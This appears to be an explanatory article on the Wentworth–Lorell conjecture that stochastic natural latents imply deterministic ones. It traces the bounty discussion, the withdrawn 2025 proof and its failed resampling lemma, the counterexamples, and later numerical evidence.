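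| Bits of the label kept | Uncertainty left by one batch | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The full label has a stochastic error of just under half a bit. Keeping three bits gives a deterministic natural latent with a slightly larger error, so the conjecture holds comfortably for these coins. A general proof using this approach would have to show that a good cut-off exists for every distribution. Wentworth and Lorell called this one of the main approaches they would try, but an arbitrary latent does not have digits ordered by importance.

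### Clustering the latent or the observables

Clustering is the natural replacement for rounding when a latent has no digits. One reader proposed grouping latent values that give similar distributions for X1 and similar distributions for X2, by dividing the space of distributions into small balls and recording only which balls a latent value's distributions fall into. The new latent still satisfies stochastic redundancy, because a function of Λ can't share more information with X1, given X2, than Λ does. Mediation gets worse by an amount that depends on the size of the balls.

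The remaining step was to show that X1 nearly determines the ball. The reader expected the probability to concentrate on a few balls but had fully worked this out only for the exact case. The reader judged the rest too much work, and Google's Gemini model did not produce a proof either. The obstacle is the same as with the coins. Smaller balls preserve mediation but leave more balls plausible after one batch, and the sketch had no rule for choosing the size.

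Wentworth and Lorell contributed an inequality for the mediation half of the problem. Write X for both observables together. The distribution P(X|Λ) contains everything Λ has to say about X, so one can round its probabilities to limited precision, which gives a coarser distribution g(Λ). Then

E[D(P(X|Λ) ‖ P(X|g(Λ)))] ≤ E[D(P(X|Λ) ‖ g(Λ))].

The left-hand side treats g(Λ) as evidence and predicts X with the updated distribution P(X|g(Λ)), while the right-hand side uses g(Λ) itself as the prediction. The inequality holds because no prediction based on g(Λ) can be more accurate than a Bayesian update on it. The right-hand side is the error introduced by rounding, which we can calculate. The left-hand side equals I(X;Λ|g(Λ)), the information about X that rounding loses, and the mediation error rises by at most that amount. But the inequality does not bound H(g(Λ)|X1), so it does not show that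 the rounded latent is deterministic.

Another reader clustered the observables instead. Each pair (x1,x2) gives a distribution for Λ, and pairs with similar distributions go into the same cluster. The cluster should mediate well, since one can approximately reconstruct Λ from it. X1 should nearly determine the cluster, since X2 adds little about Λ once X1 is known and so will rarely change the cluster. Wentworth and Lorell first objected that a function of the observables makes many conditional probabilities exactly zero, which could make the divergences infinite. They later withdrew the objection. Those zeros occur only for combinations that never happen, which add nothing to the error.

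The reader then got stuck on a small example, two flips of a coin whose probability of heads is either k or 1 − k. Among the latents the reader considered, keeping the bias is best when k is near 0, and a constant is better when k is near one half. The switch comes at about k = 0.08, where both choices have a largest error of about 0.40 bits, twice the stochastic error of the bias. A factor of two would have satisfied the bounty, but the reader could not find a clustering rule that switched at the right point and began to doubt that a constructive proof was feasible.

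When the same reader later tried to cluster latent values, they noted that many values might give the same distribution for X2 but different distributions for X1, and that all of them might remain likely after X1 is seen. The reader argued that redundancy should make this rare, because X1 would then carry information about the latent that X2 lacks. This argument is plausible but was never turned into a numerical bound.

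### A hard case built from exclusive-or

The most serious challenge in the discussion used only binary variables. Let X be 1 with probability p = 0.9. With probability r = 0.44, Z is a copy of X, and otherwise Z is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let Y be a fair coin flip. The observables are

A = X ⊕ Y and B = Z ⊕ Y,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The proposed stochastic latent is Y. Since X and Z are usually 1, A and B are usually both the opposite of Y.

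The reader who proposed this example initially wrote that A and B are independent given Y. Someone else pointed out that they are not, because Z sometimes copies X. The reader agreed and recalculated the errors. Y has a mediation error of 0.089 bits, but its redundancy errors are slightly larger, at 0.091 bits each. ε is therefore 0.091 bits, and the mistake did not affect the comparison.

The first version had compared ε with the deterministic errors of Y, a constant and a copy of A. The corrected version checked X, Y, Z, A, B, A ⊕ B and X ⊕ Y ⊕ Z. Every latent on both lists had a largest error of more than 5ε, well above the 2ε or 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for. But the lists left out A ∧ B, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. The reader found that its largest error is only about 2.5ε. The main candidates compare as follows, in bits:

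| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given A | Uncertainty given B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.089 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.03 |
| Constant | 0.529 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.47 |
| A ∧ B | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.48 |

The large ratios also depend on counting only the largest error. The three stochastic errors of Y add up to 0.27 bits, and even a copy of A has a total only 1.7 times as large.

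The reader reported that a random search easily found other distributions of X, Y and Z with ratios above 5, even with A ∧ B and its counterpart A ∨ B among the candidates. The search compared only a short list of latents, but a counterexample has to rule out every deterministic latent. No single distribution with a finite ratio could refute the conjecture for every C, which would take a family of distributions whose ratios grow without limit.

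The example does show that no method that only rounds or clusters the values of the given latent can reach 2ε or 3ε in general. Y has only two values, so the only ways to coarsen it are to keep it whole or replace it with a constant, and both have a largest error above 5ε. A ∧ B does better here because it is a function of the observables and not of Y.

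## The 2025 proof and the step that failed

The discussion under the bounty had produced no general rule for rounding or clustering a latent. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the four months after the announcement on the problem, and the proof they posted on 22 August 2025 does not need such a rule. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* first changes the latent so that one redundancy condition holds exactly, then improves it until no other latent is better, and finally merges its values. The claimed constant C was 9.

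A reader of the post gave the example of temperature affecting whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. If you know the temperature, the mirror gives you no further information about the skin. The skin also gives you almost no information about the temperature beyond what you get from the mirror. But you still can't determine the temperature from them, so it is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. According to the theorem, there is some other variable that you can nearly determine from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this variable would probably be whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader noted that this works only if goose pimples appear at roughly the same temperatures as the fog.

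### Making one redundancy condition exact

Resampling replaces Λ with a fresh draw, Λ′, from the distribution P(Λ|X2). In the coin example, this means drawing a bias at random from its distribution given only the second batch of flips. The draw doesn't depend on X1 once X2 is known, so X1 provides no further information about Λ′, and I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero.

The other two errors may grow, and the proof needs a limit on how much. The limit came from a lemma that johnswentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, had posted the day before ("johnswentworth" is Wentworth's username). If I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both at most ε, the lemma gives

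I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε.

To bound the mediation error, Wentworth and Lorell used the same lemma with the variables in different roles. After resampling, the joint distribution is P(X2) P(X1|X2) P(Λ|X2). X1 and Λ have the same role in this expression, so keeping Λ and redrawing X1 from P(X1|X2) would give the same distribution. X1 is then the latent, and X2 and Λ are the observables. The lemma requires I(X1;Λ|X2) and I(X1;X2|Λ) to be small, which they are, because the first is a redundancy error and the second is the mediation error of the original latent. They concluded that the mediation error of Λ′ is also at most 9ε.

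### Finding a latent that no other beats

Λ′ may still be random, so Wentworth and Lorell replaced it with a Pareto-optimal latent that does at least as well as Λ′ on all three errors. A latent is Pareto optimal if no other latent does at least as well on all three errors and better on at least one. One of the errors of Λ′ is zero, so the same error must be zero for the replacement.

To describe such latents, they minimized a weighted sum of the errors,

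w1 I(Λ;X2|X1) + w2 I(Λ;X1|X2) + w3 I(X1;X2|Λ),

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The probabilities of X1 and X2 stay fixed, and the minimization runs over every rule P(Λ|X1,X2). Every Pareto-optimal latent minimizes this sum for some choice of weights. The reason is that flipping an independent coin to choose between two latents, and recording the outcome, gives a latent whose errors are averages of theirs, so the achievable errors form a convex set.

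At a minimum, moving a little probability from one possible latent value to another cannot change the sum to first order. Take two values, λ and λ*, that are both possible for the same pair (x1,x2). After one substitutes the exact redundancy condition, P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x2), the first-order condition reduces to

w1 log [P(x2|λ) / P(x2|λ*)] = (w1 + w3) log [P(x1|λ) / P(x1|λ*)].

The left side depends on x2 but not on x1, and the right side depends on x1 but not on x2. Both sides must therefore be constant. This makes P(x1|λ) a fixed multiple of P(x1|λ*) for every x1, and since each distribution adds up to 1, the multiple must be 1. So λ and λ* give exactly the same distribution for X1. (The proof assumes that every combination of X1, X2 and the original Λ has positive probability, so that X2 alone decides which latent values are possible.)

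### Merging the values

The last part of the proof merges any two latent values that are both possible for some x2. The mediation error does not change, because the merged values already gave the same distribution for X1. The redundancy errors can't increase, because the merged latent is a function of the old one.

After all the merging, each x2 determines the value of the merged latent Γ, so H(Γ|X2) = 0. It follows that H(Γ|X1,X2) = 0, so H(Γ|X1) equals the redundancy error I(Γ;X2|X1). Γ is therefore a deterministic natural latent with errors of 0, 9ε and 9ε.

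This surprised Wentworth and Lorell, who had found the structure by simplifying the first-order condition on paper. Their numerical experiments had often produced Pareto-optimal latents that could not be merged in this way. In the discussion of the post, they called the resampling step "load bearing" because the simplification appears only when one redundancy error is exactly zero.

The argument about Pareto-optimal latents has a gap separate from the problem with resampling. If w1 and w3 are both zero, the equation above reduces to 0 = 0 and gives no information about λ and λ*. A small example shows that this can happen. Let X2 be a fair coin flip, and let X1 and Λ each be a copy of X2 that is wrong 10% of the time, with independent mistakes. Then one of Λ's redundancy errors is exactly zero, and its other two errors are 0.21 bits each. The merged latent would have to be a function of X2,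 so it could only be a constant or a copy of X2. The constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and the copy has 0.47 bits of uncertainty given X1. Each is worse than Λ on one error, although the proof requires a merged latent that is no worse on any.

A small change δ in the rule for Λ raises the redundancy error that was zero by only about δ², but it can lower the other errors by an amount proportional to δ. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore keeps that error at zero only if it has all the weight, which is why the other weights vanish. The example doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the copy's largest error is only 2.2 times that of Λ. But it means that the proof as written would have been incomplete even with a valid resampling lemma.

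### The argument for the resampling lemma

The resampling lemma is intuitively plausible. If X1 and X2 contain nearly the same information about Λ, redrawing Λ from X2 should hardly matter to someone who sees X1. Wentworth and Lorell called the claim "surprisingly tricky to prove". Their argument had three parts.

They began by shrinking the errors. Suppose someone reports Λ with probability p and otherwise reports a blank. This multiplies every error, before and after resampling, by exactly p. If the lemma failed for any distribution, it would therefore also fail for one with arbitrarily small errors, so it would be enough to prove the lemma for very small errors.

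For small errors they replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence by a quantity that is easier to handle:

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The sum is a squared Hellinger distance, which is the square of the ordinary distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Unlike Kullback-Leibler divergences, ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

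The rest of the proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ′|X1), with P(Λ|X1,X2) and P(Λ|X1) as intermediate points. The two redundancy conditions limit the average distance from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ|X1,X2), and from P(Λ|X1,X2) to P(Λ|X1), to √(ε/2) each. The distance from P(Λ|X1) to P(Λ′|X1) has the same limit because averaging over X2 can't increase the distance. The sum is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

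Soon after the post appeared, Gillen had commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and made him "kinda suspicious", while everything else made sense to him. Wentworth answered that they had been looking for transformations that turn one latent into another with known errors, and that scaling was almost the first one they tried.

### Why the approximation fails

In mid-October 2025 Gillen and Harwood, who were studying the lemma for a project at the research group Dovetail, commented on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* to report a mistake in the proof. The mistake is in the approximation that connects the shrinking step to the geometry, both of which are correct. The approximation requires the ratio Q(x)/P(x) to be close to 1 for every outcome, and shrinking does not bring the ratio any closer to 1.

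For example, suppose that P gives some outcome a probability of z and Q gives it z/100, with all the remaining probability on a second outcome. As z shrinks, the two distributions become nearly identical overall, but the ratio for the rare outcome stays at 100. The divergence is about 3.6z in natural-log units, whereas the approximation gives 1.6z. Making z smaller does not reduce the relative error, because both values shrink in proportion. Reporting Λ only with probability p has the same effect, since it multiplies both probabilities of every latent value by p.

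Wentworth and Lorell first responded that the flaw might not invalidate the proof. Gillen and Harwood had pointed to a third-order term that does not vanish, but in the full expansion that term is multiplied by P(x), which does go to zero. However, the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it. After going through Gillen and Harwood's code and the algebra, Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the step was invalid.

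The error matters only when one converts distances back into divergences. The distance between P(Λ|X2) and P(Λ′|X1) is small on average, but this doesn't guarantee a comparably small divergence, because the divergence also depends on how improbable the rare outcomes are.

### The counterexamples

Gillen and Harwood found the mistake because they already had a counterexample to the lemma. In their example, the new redundancy error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones, whereas the lemma allows a factor of 9. Wentworth and Lorell then constructed a family of cases with an adjustable parameter r. As the rare outcomes in this family become rarer, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones approaches 5(r+1)/11. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no constant could replace the 9. Gillen and Harwood soon added another example whose ratio goes to infinity.

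A simplified version shows the cause. X1 and X2 are bits that nearly always match, and m is the small probability that they don't.

| X1 | X2 | Probability | Λ | Λ′, redrawn from X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | fair coin | fair coin |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 − m | always 1 | always 1 |
| 1 | 0 | m | always 1 | fair coin |

The original latent depends only on X1, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is zero. Someone who sees X2 = 0 expects a fair coin, and this prediction wastes one bit in the rare mismatched case, so I(Λ;X1|X2) is about m bits.

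After resampling, Λ′ is a fair coin in the mismatched case too, so it is 0 about half the time. But someone who has seen X1 = 1 expects Λ′ to be 1 almost with certainty. A 0 is a great surprise to this person, and it becomes a greater one as mismatches become rarer. When m is one in a thousand, the new error is 4.7 times the old one. At one in a million the factor is 9.7, which already violates the lemma, and at one in a trillion it is 19.7. The factor rises by about 5 each time mismatches become a thousand times rarer, without limit. (The lemma excludes zero probabilities, of which this example has several, but replacing them with much smaller positive ones hardly changes the errors.)

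The lemma uses only the two redundancy conditions, and Λ is a poor mediator in this example. But the new error can also exceed the old ones when the latent satisfies mediation, as every natural latent does. In another counterexample from Gillen and Harwood, which covers this case, the new error is 3.39 times the sum of the three old errors and more than 9.77 times the largest. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical work in August had suggested that the new error in such cases was never more than roughly the sum.

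### Why the early warnings looked like rounding errors

Wentworth and Lorell had found similar numerical counterexamples, with almost all the probability on a single outcome, and attributed them to numerical error. Gillen was also "totally convinced" that his own results came from numerical error, and spent a full day looking for the fault in his code. He and Harwood had wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to improve the proof, and at that point they were confident of every step in it.

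The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, and a program may calculate these errors as tiny differences between much larger entropies. With mismatches of one in a trillion, subtracting entropies of about 1 bit leaves only about four reliable digits. Wentworth and Lorell used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰ in one test of their family, which would leave no reliable digits. Gillen and Harwood settled the question with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program that can work to higher precision, although Gillen later noticed that SymPy also sometimes lost precision without warning.

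The earlier searches had also seemed to confirm the lemma. The August post includes a plot of the largest new error that an optimizer could find for each total of the old errors. By eye, the ratio of the new error to that total never exceeded about 4. Wentworth and Lorell took this to mean a bound of about 8ε, close to the 9ε in the proof, and expected to improve the bound to 4ε. But the worst cases have extremely small errors. In the simplified example, the ratio passes 9 only when mismatches are rarer than about one in 400,000, and a plot on an ordinary scale would squeeze all such cases into a corner.

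### The search for another measure of error

A few days into the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was an over 80% chance that they had found a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They saw two ways forward. One was to simplify the counterexamples until they understood the phenomenon and could build new theory around it. The other was to stop measuring errors by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a diagram, if they could find a principled reason to use another measure.

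Their first candidate ignored the latent when comparing distributions. If Q is the distribution that a diagram prescribes, the error would be

D(P(X) ‖ Σ_λ Q(X,λ)) instead of D(P(X,Λ) ‖ Q(X,Λ)).

The idea was that errors should ultimately concern predictions about observables rather than variables inside someone's mind. But for a redundancy condition, Q is P(X) P(Λ|X2), and summing over the latent gives back P(X). The error would be zero for every latent, so every latent would satisfy the condition. When this came up in the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the new form did not work for redundancy.

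Another commenter worried that the new measure could miss large mediation errors. Suppose a latent records whether two independent fair coins match. The ordinary mediation error is one bit, but the new measure gives zero because the diagram still predicts two independent fair coins after summing over the latent. An agent who learned the latent and then used the diagram to make predictions would do badly despite the zero error.

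At the end of October, Lorell found that resampling works if the errors are measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of two distributions from their average. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no single outcome can make the divergence very large. The square root of the divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so an argument much like the one in the failed lemma gives a valid proof. If all three original errors are at most ε in the new measure, one redundancy error becomes zero and the other two errors are at most 9ε, the same constant as before.

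This showed that the geometric idea was sound, but Lorell was not sure the theory's measure of error should change. The rest of the theory uses Kullback-Leibler divergences, and the diagram Λ ← X1 → Λ has an error of H(Λ|X1) only with those. The bounty also asked for bounds on conditional entropies and mutual informations.

Gillen and Harwood doubted that a new measure was necessary. They had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the conjecture without finding one. Harwood reported in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that the best deterministic latents in their tests appeared to be at most about twice as bad as the best stochastic ones.

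### Chaining two approximations

Wentworth and Lorell also tried to keep the old measure and prove a different lemma. Replacing Λ by a draw from P(Λ|X2) forces the distribution to satisfy the diagram X1 → X2 → Λ exactly. One can then force the result to satisfy a second diagram, such as the mediation diagram. They conjectured that if the original distribution P nearly satisfies each diagram separately, the final distribution differs from P by at most a constant times the sum of the separate errors. They called this property chainability. A quick numerical test on one redundancy condition followed by mediation suggested that the constant could be 1.

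Lorell soon found numerically that the most general version, for arbitrary diagrams, was false. The versions that involved only the conditions for natural latents still looked plausible, and Wentworth and Lorell sketched a strategy for proving them. They needed a distance under which forcing a diagram never moves two distributions further apart, because the triangle inequality would then give the result directly. The distance also had to equal the Kullback-Leibler divergence at P, and they did not find one that met both requirements.

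The following day they had a proof for the two redundancy diagrams, after working on it overnight with a language model, and it needed no new distance. Let Q = P(X) P(Λ|X1) be the result of forcing P through X1, and let S = P(X) P(Λ|X2) be the result of forcing it through X2. Let R be the result of forcing P through X1 and then X2, so that R = P(X) Q(Λ|X2). The theorem is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S),

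and the argument has three lines:

1. D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). Averaging P(Λ|X1,X2) and P(Λ|X1) over X1, with X2 fixed, gives the latent's distribution in S and in R respectively, and averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase their divergence.
2. D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The ratio of S to R depends only on X2 and Λ, and P and S agree about those two variables.
3. Substituting the inequality from line 1 into line 2 gives the theorem.

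The two terms on the right of the theorem are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), so the theorem gives a bound with a constant of 1, where the failed lemma had 9. It does not restore that lemma, however, because chainability bounds the divergence from the original distribution, and the lemma needed a bound on the divergence from the resampled one.

In the mismatched-bits example, forcing the original distribution through X2 and then X1 gives Λ a probability of about m of being 0 when X1 = 1. In the original distribution, Λ is always 1 in that case, so the divergence is only about 0.7m bits. In the resampled distribution, Λ is sometimes 0 in that case, and the divergence is 9.7m bits for m of one in a million. The August 2025 proof needed the resampled latent itself to be good, because the next step was to improve and merge it.

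### Which results depended on the withdrawn proof

Wentworth and Lorell had expected the August theorem to be foundational for "basically all" of their later work on natural latents. Because of it, they intended to drop stochastic latents almost entirely. They also planned to use it to analyse data. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to find in a dataset, since one only has to look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The theorem would have guaranteed a deterministic relationship behind every such triple, which researchers could then try to compute. Without it, they can still search for triples, but there may be no equally good deterministic relationship to compute.

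The withdrawn result did not affect the published theorems about translation, because none of their proofs uses it. These proofs include those in the September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell and in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, and the entropy proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. The March 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell came before the lemma, as did *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a June 2024 post with a separate theorem about resampling.

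The September paper's explanations are less secure than its theorems. The withdrawal undermined Wentworth and Lorell's stated reason for rewriting the earlier paper, and it also affects one of the examples. The paper lists the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but its definition requires each batch of rolls to nearly determine the latent, and no batch nearly determines the exact bias. The August theorem would have guaranteed a deterministic latent with errors at most nine times the stochastic errors of the bias. Without that theorem, the example needed either its own proof or a return to the stochastic definition.

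Wentworth and Lorell later added a notice to the proof post saying that one step was invalid and that they had not been able to repair it. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell thanked Gillen and Harwood for finding the flaw and said there had been no fix to the old proof.

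## What small cases and numerical search showed

After the 2025 proof failed, the conjecture had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Harwood and Gillen, who had found the flaw, kept working part-time and posted their results in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* in January 2026. They did not find a general proof, but in the cases they could check, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. This ratio compares the sums of the three errors, not the largest errors.

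### Three latents that always exist

A constant latent, a copy of X1, and a copy of X2 are available for every pair of observables. The constant has no entropy, so its only error is the mediation error, I(X1;X2). A copy of one observable mediates perfectly, so its only error is its entropy given the other observable, which is H(X1|X2) for a copy of X1 and H(X2|X1) for a copy of X2.

The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

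min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

A constant latent does well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy of one observable does well when they are nearly identical. The difficult cases are in between. Since I(X1;X2) and H(X2|X1) add up to H(X2), the smaller of them is at most half of H(X2). For two binary observables, the bound is therefore at most half a bit.

Harwood had also shown that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2), because someone who knows X1 is uncertain only about X2. The January post incorrectly adds that the mediation error of such a function is at most I(X1;X2). If X1 and X2 are independent fair coins and the latent records whether they match, I(X1;X2) is zero but the mediation error is one bit. Nothing else in the post depends on that claim.

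### Two flips of a biased coin

A reader of *$500 Bounty Problem*, which announced the first bounty, used two flips of a coin, X1 and X2, as a simple test case. The coin's probability of heads is either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal chance. Each flip is 50/50 on its own, but the two flips agree with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905.

Someone who has seen one flip has h(0.095) = 0.453 bits of uncertainty about the other, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The flips therefore share 1 − 0.453 = 0.547 bits.

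The coin's true bias has no mediation error, because the flips are independent given the bias. If X2 is already known, learning the bias reduces the uncertainty about X1 from 0.453 bits to h(0.05) = 0.286 bits. The redundancy error I(Λ;X1|X2) is therefore 0.167 bits. The other redundancy error is the same, so the total is 0.333 bits.

Under the deterministic conditions the bias does worse. One flip leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about which bias the coin has, so the total is 0.573 bits. The alternatives compare as follows, in bits:

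| Deterministic latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given X1 | Uncertainty given X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bias | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.573 |
| Constant | 0.547 | 0 | 0 | 0.547 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Whether both flips are heads | 0.007 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.459 |

The copy has the smallest total error, 1.36 times the stochastic total of the bias. The last latent in the table has almost as small a total, and its largest error is half that of the copy. Which latent is best can therefore depend on whether we add the errors or take the largest.

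For two flips like these, no function of the observables has a smaller total error than the better of the constant and the copy. A commenter on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* later posted a short argument for this, written by the language model Claude Opus 5. The four possible outcomes can be arranged in a square so that neighbouring corners have one flip in common. If a latent has different values at two neighbouring corners, someone who knows only the common flip can't tell which value it has, which adds h(0.095)/2 to the redundancy errors. A latent that is not constant must change value at least twice around the square, so its total error is at least h(0.095), which is the total error of the copy.

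### Why the true bias is not the best stochastic latent

The conjecture compares the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one, and the true bias is not the best. An identity in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* helps explain this. For any latent over any two observables,

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

If Λ is a perfect mediator, the last term is zero, and the redundancy errors add up to the information Λ carries about the observables beyond what they share. In the coin example, the bias carries 0.880 bits about the two flips, which is 0.333 more than the 0.547 they share. The information theorist Aaron Wyner proved in the 1970s that no perfect mediator for such a pair carries less than 0.880 bits, so the redundancy errors must total at least 0.333 bits when there is no mediation error. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables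 Share* connects Wyner's result to natural latents.

Allowing a small mediation error lowers the total. One such latent copies one of the two flips, chosen at random, 92% of the time and is an unrelated fair coin flip the other 8%, with no record of which happened. Its mediation error is 0.063 bits, but its redundancy errors fall to 0.101 bits each. The total is 0.265 bits, about the lowest a latent with two values can reach here. The copy's total of 0.453 bits is 1.71 times as large. The true bias has the same relationship to the flips as a latent of this type with only about 0.6% noise.

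The exclusive-or example from the bounty discussion belongs to the same family. Its observables A and B are each 50/50 and disagree about 10% of the time, so they have the same joint distribution as two flips of a slightly less biased coin. The proposed latent Y has a total error close to the best for that pair.

### The nearly complete proof for balanced bits

Harwood and Gillen studied all pairs of 50/50 binary observables. A single number δ describes such a pair. The two outcomes in which the observables agree each have probability 1/4 + δ, and the other two each have 1/4 − δ. The coin with biases 0.05 and 0.95 has δ = 0.2025.

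A latent with two values adds four more parameters, one for its probability in each of the four outcomes. The program Mathematica could not minimize the total stochastic error over all four parameters, so Harwood and Gillen first looked for patterns in the numerical solutions. They found two, for positive δ:

- When δ is below 1/8, so that the observables disagree more than a quarter of the time, the best stochastic latent is equivalent to a constant. Randomness then gives no advantage, and the ratio is exactly 1.
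- When δ is above 1/8, the best latent is a fair coin flip whenever the observables disagree. When they agree, it matches their common value with some probability, which is the same for both values.

The second pattern leaves one unknown probability, so the condition for a minimum is a polynomial equation of degree six. Harwood and Gillen solved it in Mathematica as a function of δ. They also calculated how the total error responds to small changes in all four original parameters. Every such change increases the error, so the solution is a local minimum.

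The ratio of the best deterministic total to this minimum peaks at 1.81792, at δ = 0.194986. At this peak, the observables disagree 11% of the time, and the constant and the copies both have totals of exactly half a bit, the largest value the bound can have for binary observables. Away from the peak, one of these simple latents has a lower total and the ratio falls. It is about 1.1 when the observables disagree 0.1% of the time. This is reassuring because the resampling lemma had failed where disagreements were very rare.

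The proof is incomplete because Harwood and Gillen did not show that the local minimum is global, although they expected this to be fairly easy to do by checking every other point where the gradient is zero. They also considered only latents with two values, and a complete proof would have to rule out much better latents with three or more.

### Searching beyond balanced bits

Making the binary observables unbalanced changed the curves but did not seem to increase the worst ratio. Harwood and Gillen again found no ratio above 1.82, after a lot of manual work and tens of hours of automated searches. With unbalanced observables, the three simple latents are not always the best deterministic ones, especially when one value of an observable is much more common than the other.

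A greater concern was that the ratio might grow with the number of values the observables can take. A long search over 3×3 tables tested this. An outer loop proposed joint distributions of X1 and X2 using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide where to look next. For each distribution, an inner loop looked for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but in those cases the inner loop had stopped at a bad local minimum.

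Local minima can distort the ratio in either direction. If the optimizer misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, which looks like a counterexample and gets checked. Missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio too low, which gives researchers no reason to recheck the result. Harwood and Gillen warned that the problem gets rapidly worse as the tables grow.

The figure of 1.79 is itself a sign of incomplete search. A 3×3 table can reproduce any 2×2 table by giving the third row and column zero probability, so the worst ratio for 3×3 tables can't be lower than the 1.82 already found for 2×2 tables. The search therefore did not reach the true maximum, and it gives only weak evidence about how the ratio changes with size. (Others later established that C must be at least 1.948.)

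### The evidence from Jensen-Shannon divergence

Besides the failed search for counterexamples, Harwood and Gillen gave two other reasons to believe the conjecture. It is true when all the errors are zero, and it seemed to be true when errors are measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second reason relies on the repaired resampling step from Lorell (2025), *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

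Let ε1 and ε2 be the two redundancy errors of the original latent in that measure, and εm its mediation error. After the latent is redrawn from X1, the two errors that remain are at most

(2√ε1 + √ε2)² and (2√ε1 + √εm)².

Both are at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + εm). Lorell then tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables, using random distributions and an optimizer that searched for violations, and found none. A commenter had a language model write a separate search, which also found none.

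The repaired step does not prove the conjecture, even in the new measure. The latent can still be random after resampling, and the 2025 proof removed that randomness with an optimization argument specific to Kullback-Leibler divergences. The result therefore supports no more than "seems to be true."

### Why mixing latents gives the wrong inequality

Many stochastic latents are mixtures of deterministic ones, with no record of which one was used. For example, one can flip a coin to decide whether to copy X1 or X2 and then forget the result. Harwood and Gillen hoped to use this to show that a stochastic latent can't be much better than the deterministic latents it is made from.

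Suppose a latent follows a rule R with probability a and a rule S otherwise, and let P be the resulting joint distribution. Write P′, R′ and S′ for the distributions that one of the redundancy diagrams prescribes in each case. Because P′ = P(X1,X2) P(Λ|X1), it is the same mixture of R′ and S′ as P is of R and S. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

D(P‖P′) ≤ a D(R‖R′) + (1 − a) D(S‖S′).

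The inequality gives an upper bound on a stochastic error, on the left, in terms of an average of deterministic errors, on the right. This is close to what the conjecture needs, but a proof has to bound the stochastic error from below. In the coin example, each copy has a redundancy error of 0.453 bits on one condition and none on the other, for an average of 0.226 bits per condition. An equal mixture of the two copies has an error of only 0.181 bits on each condition. Mixing therefore reduces the average error, and the conjecture requires a limit on that reduction.

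Mathematicians have proved "reverse Jensen" inequalities, which limit the gap between the two sides. The bounds that Harwood and Gillen derived from them had the form

ε_stoch ≥ k ε_det − c,

where k and c are positive constants. When the deterministic error is below c/k, the right side is negative and the inequality has no content. Equivalently, ε_det/ε_stoch is at most (1 + c/ε_stoch)/k, which goes to infinity as the stochastic error approaches zero. The terms of the bounty had ruled out this sort of fixed remainder.

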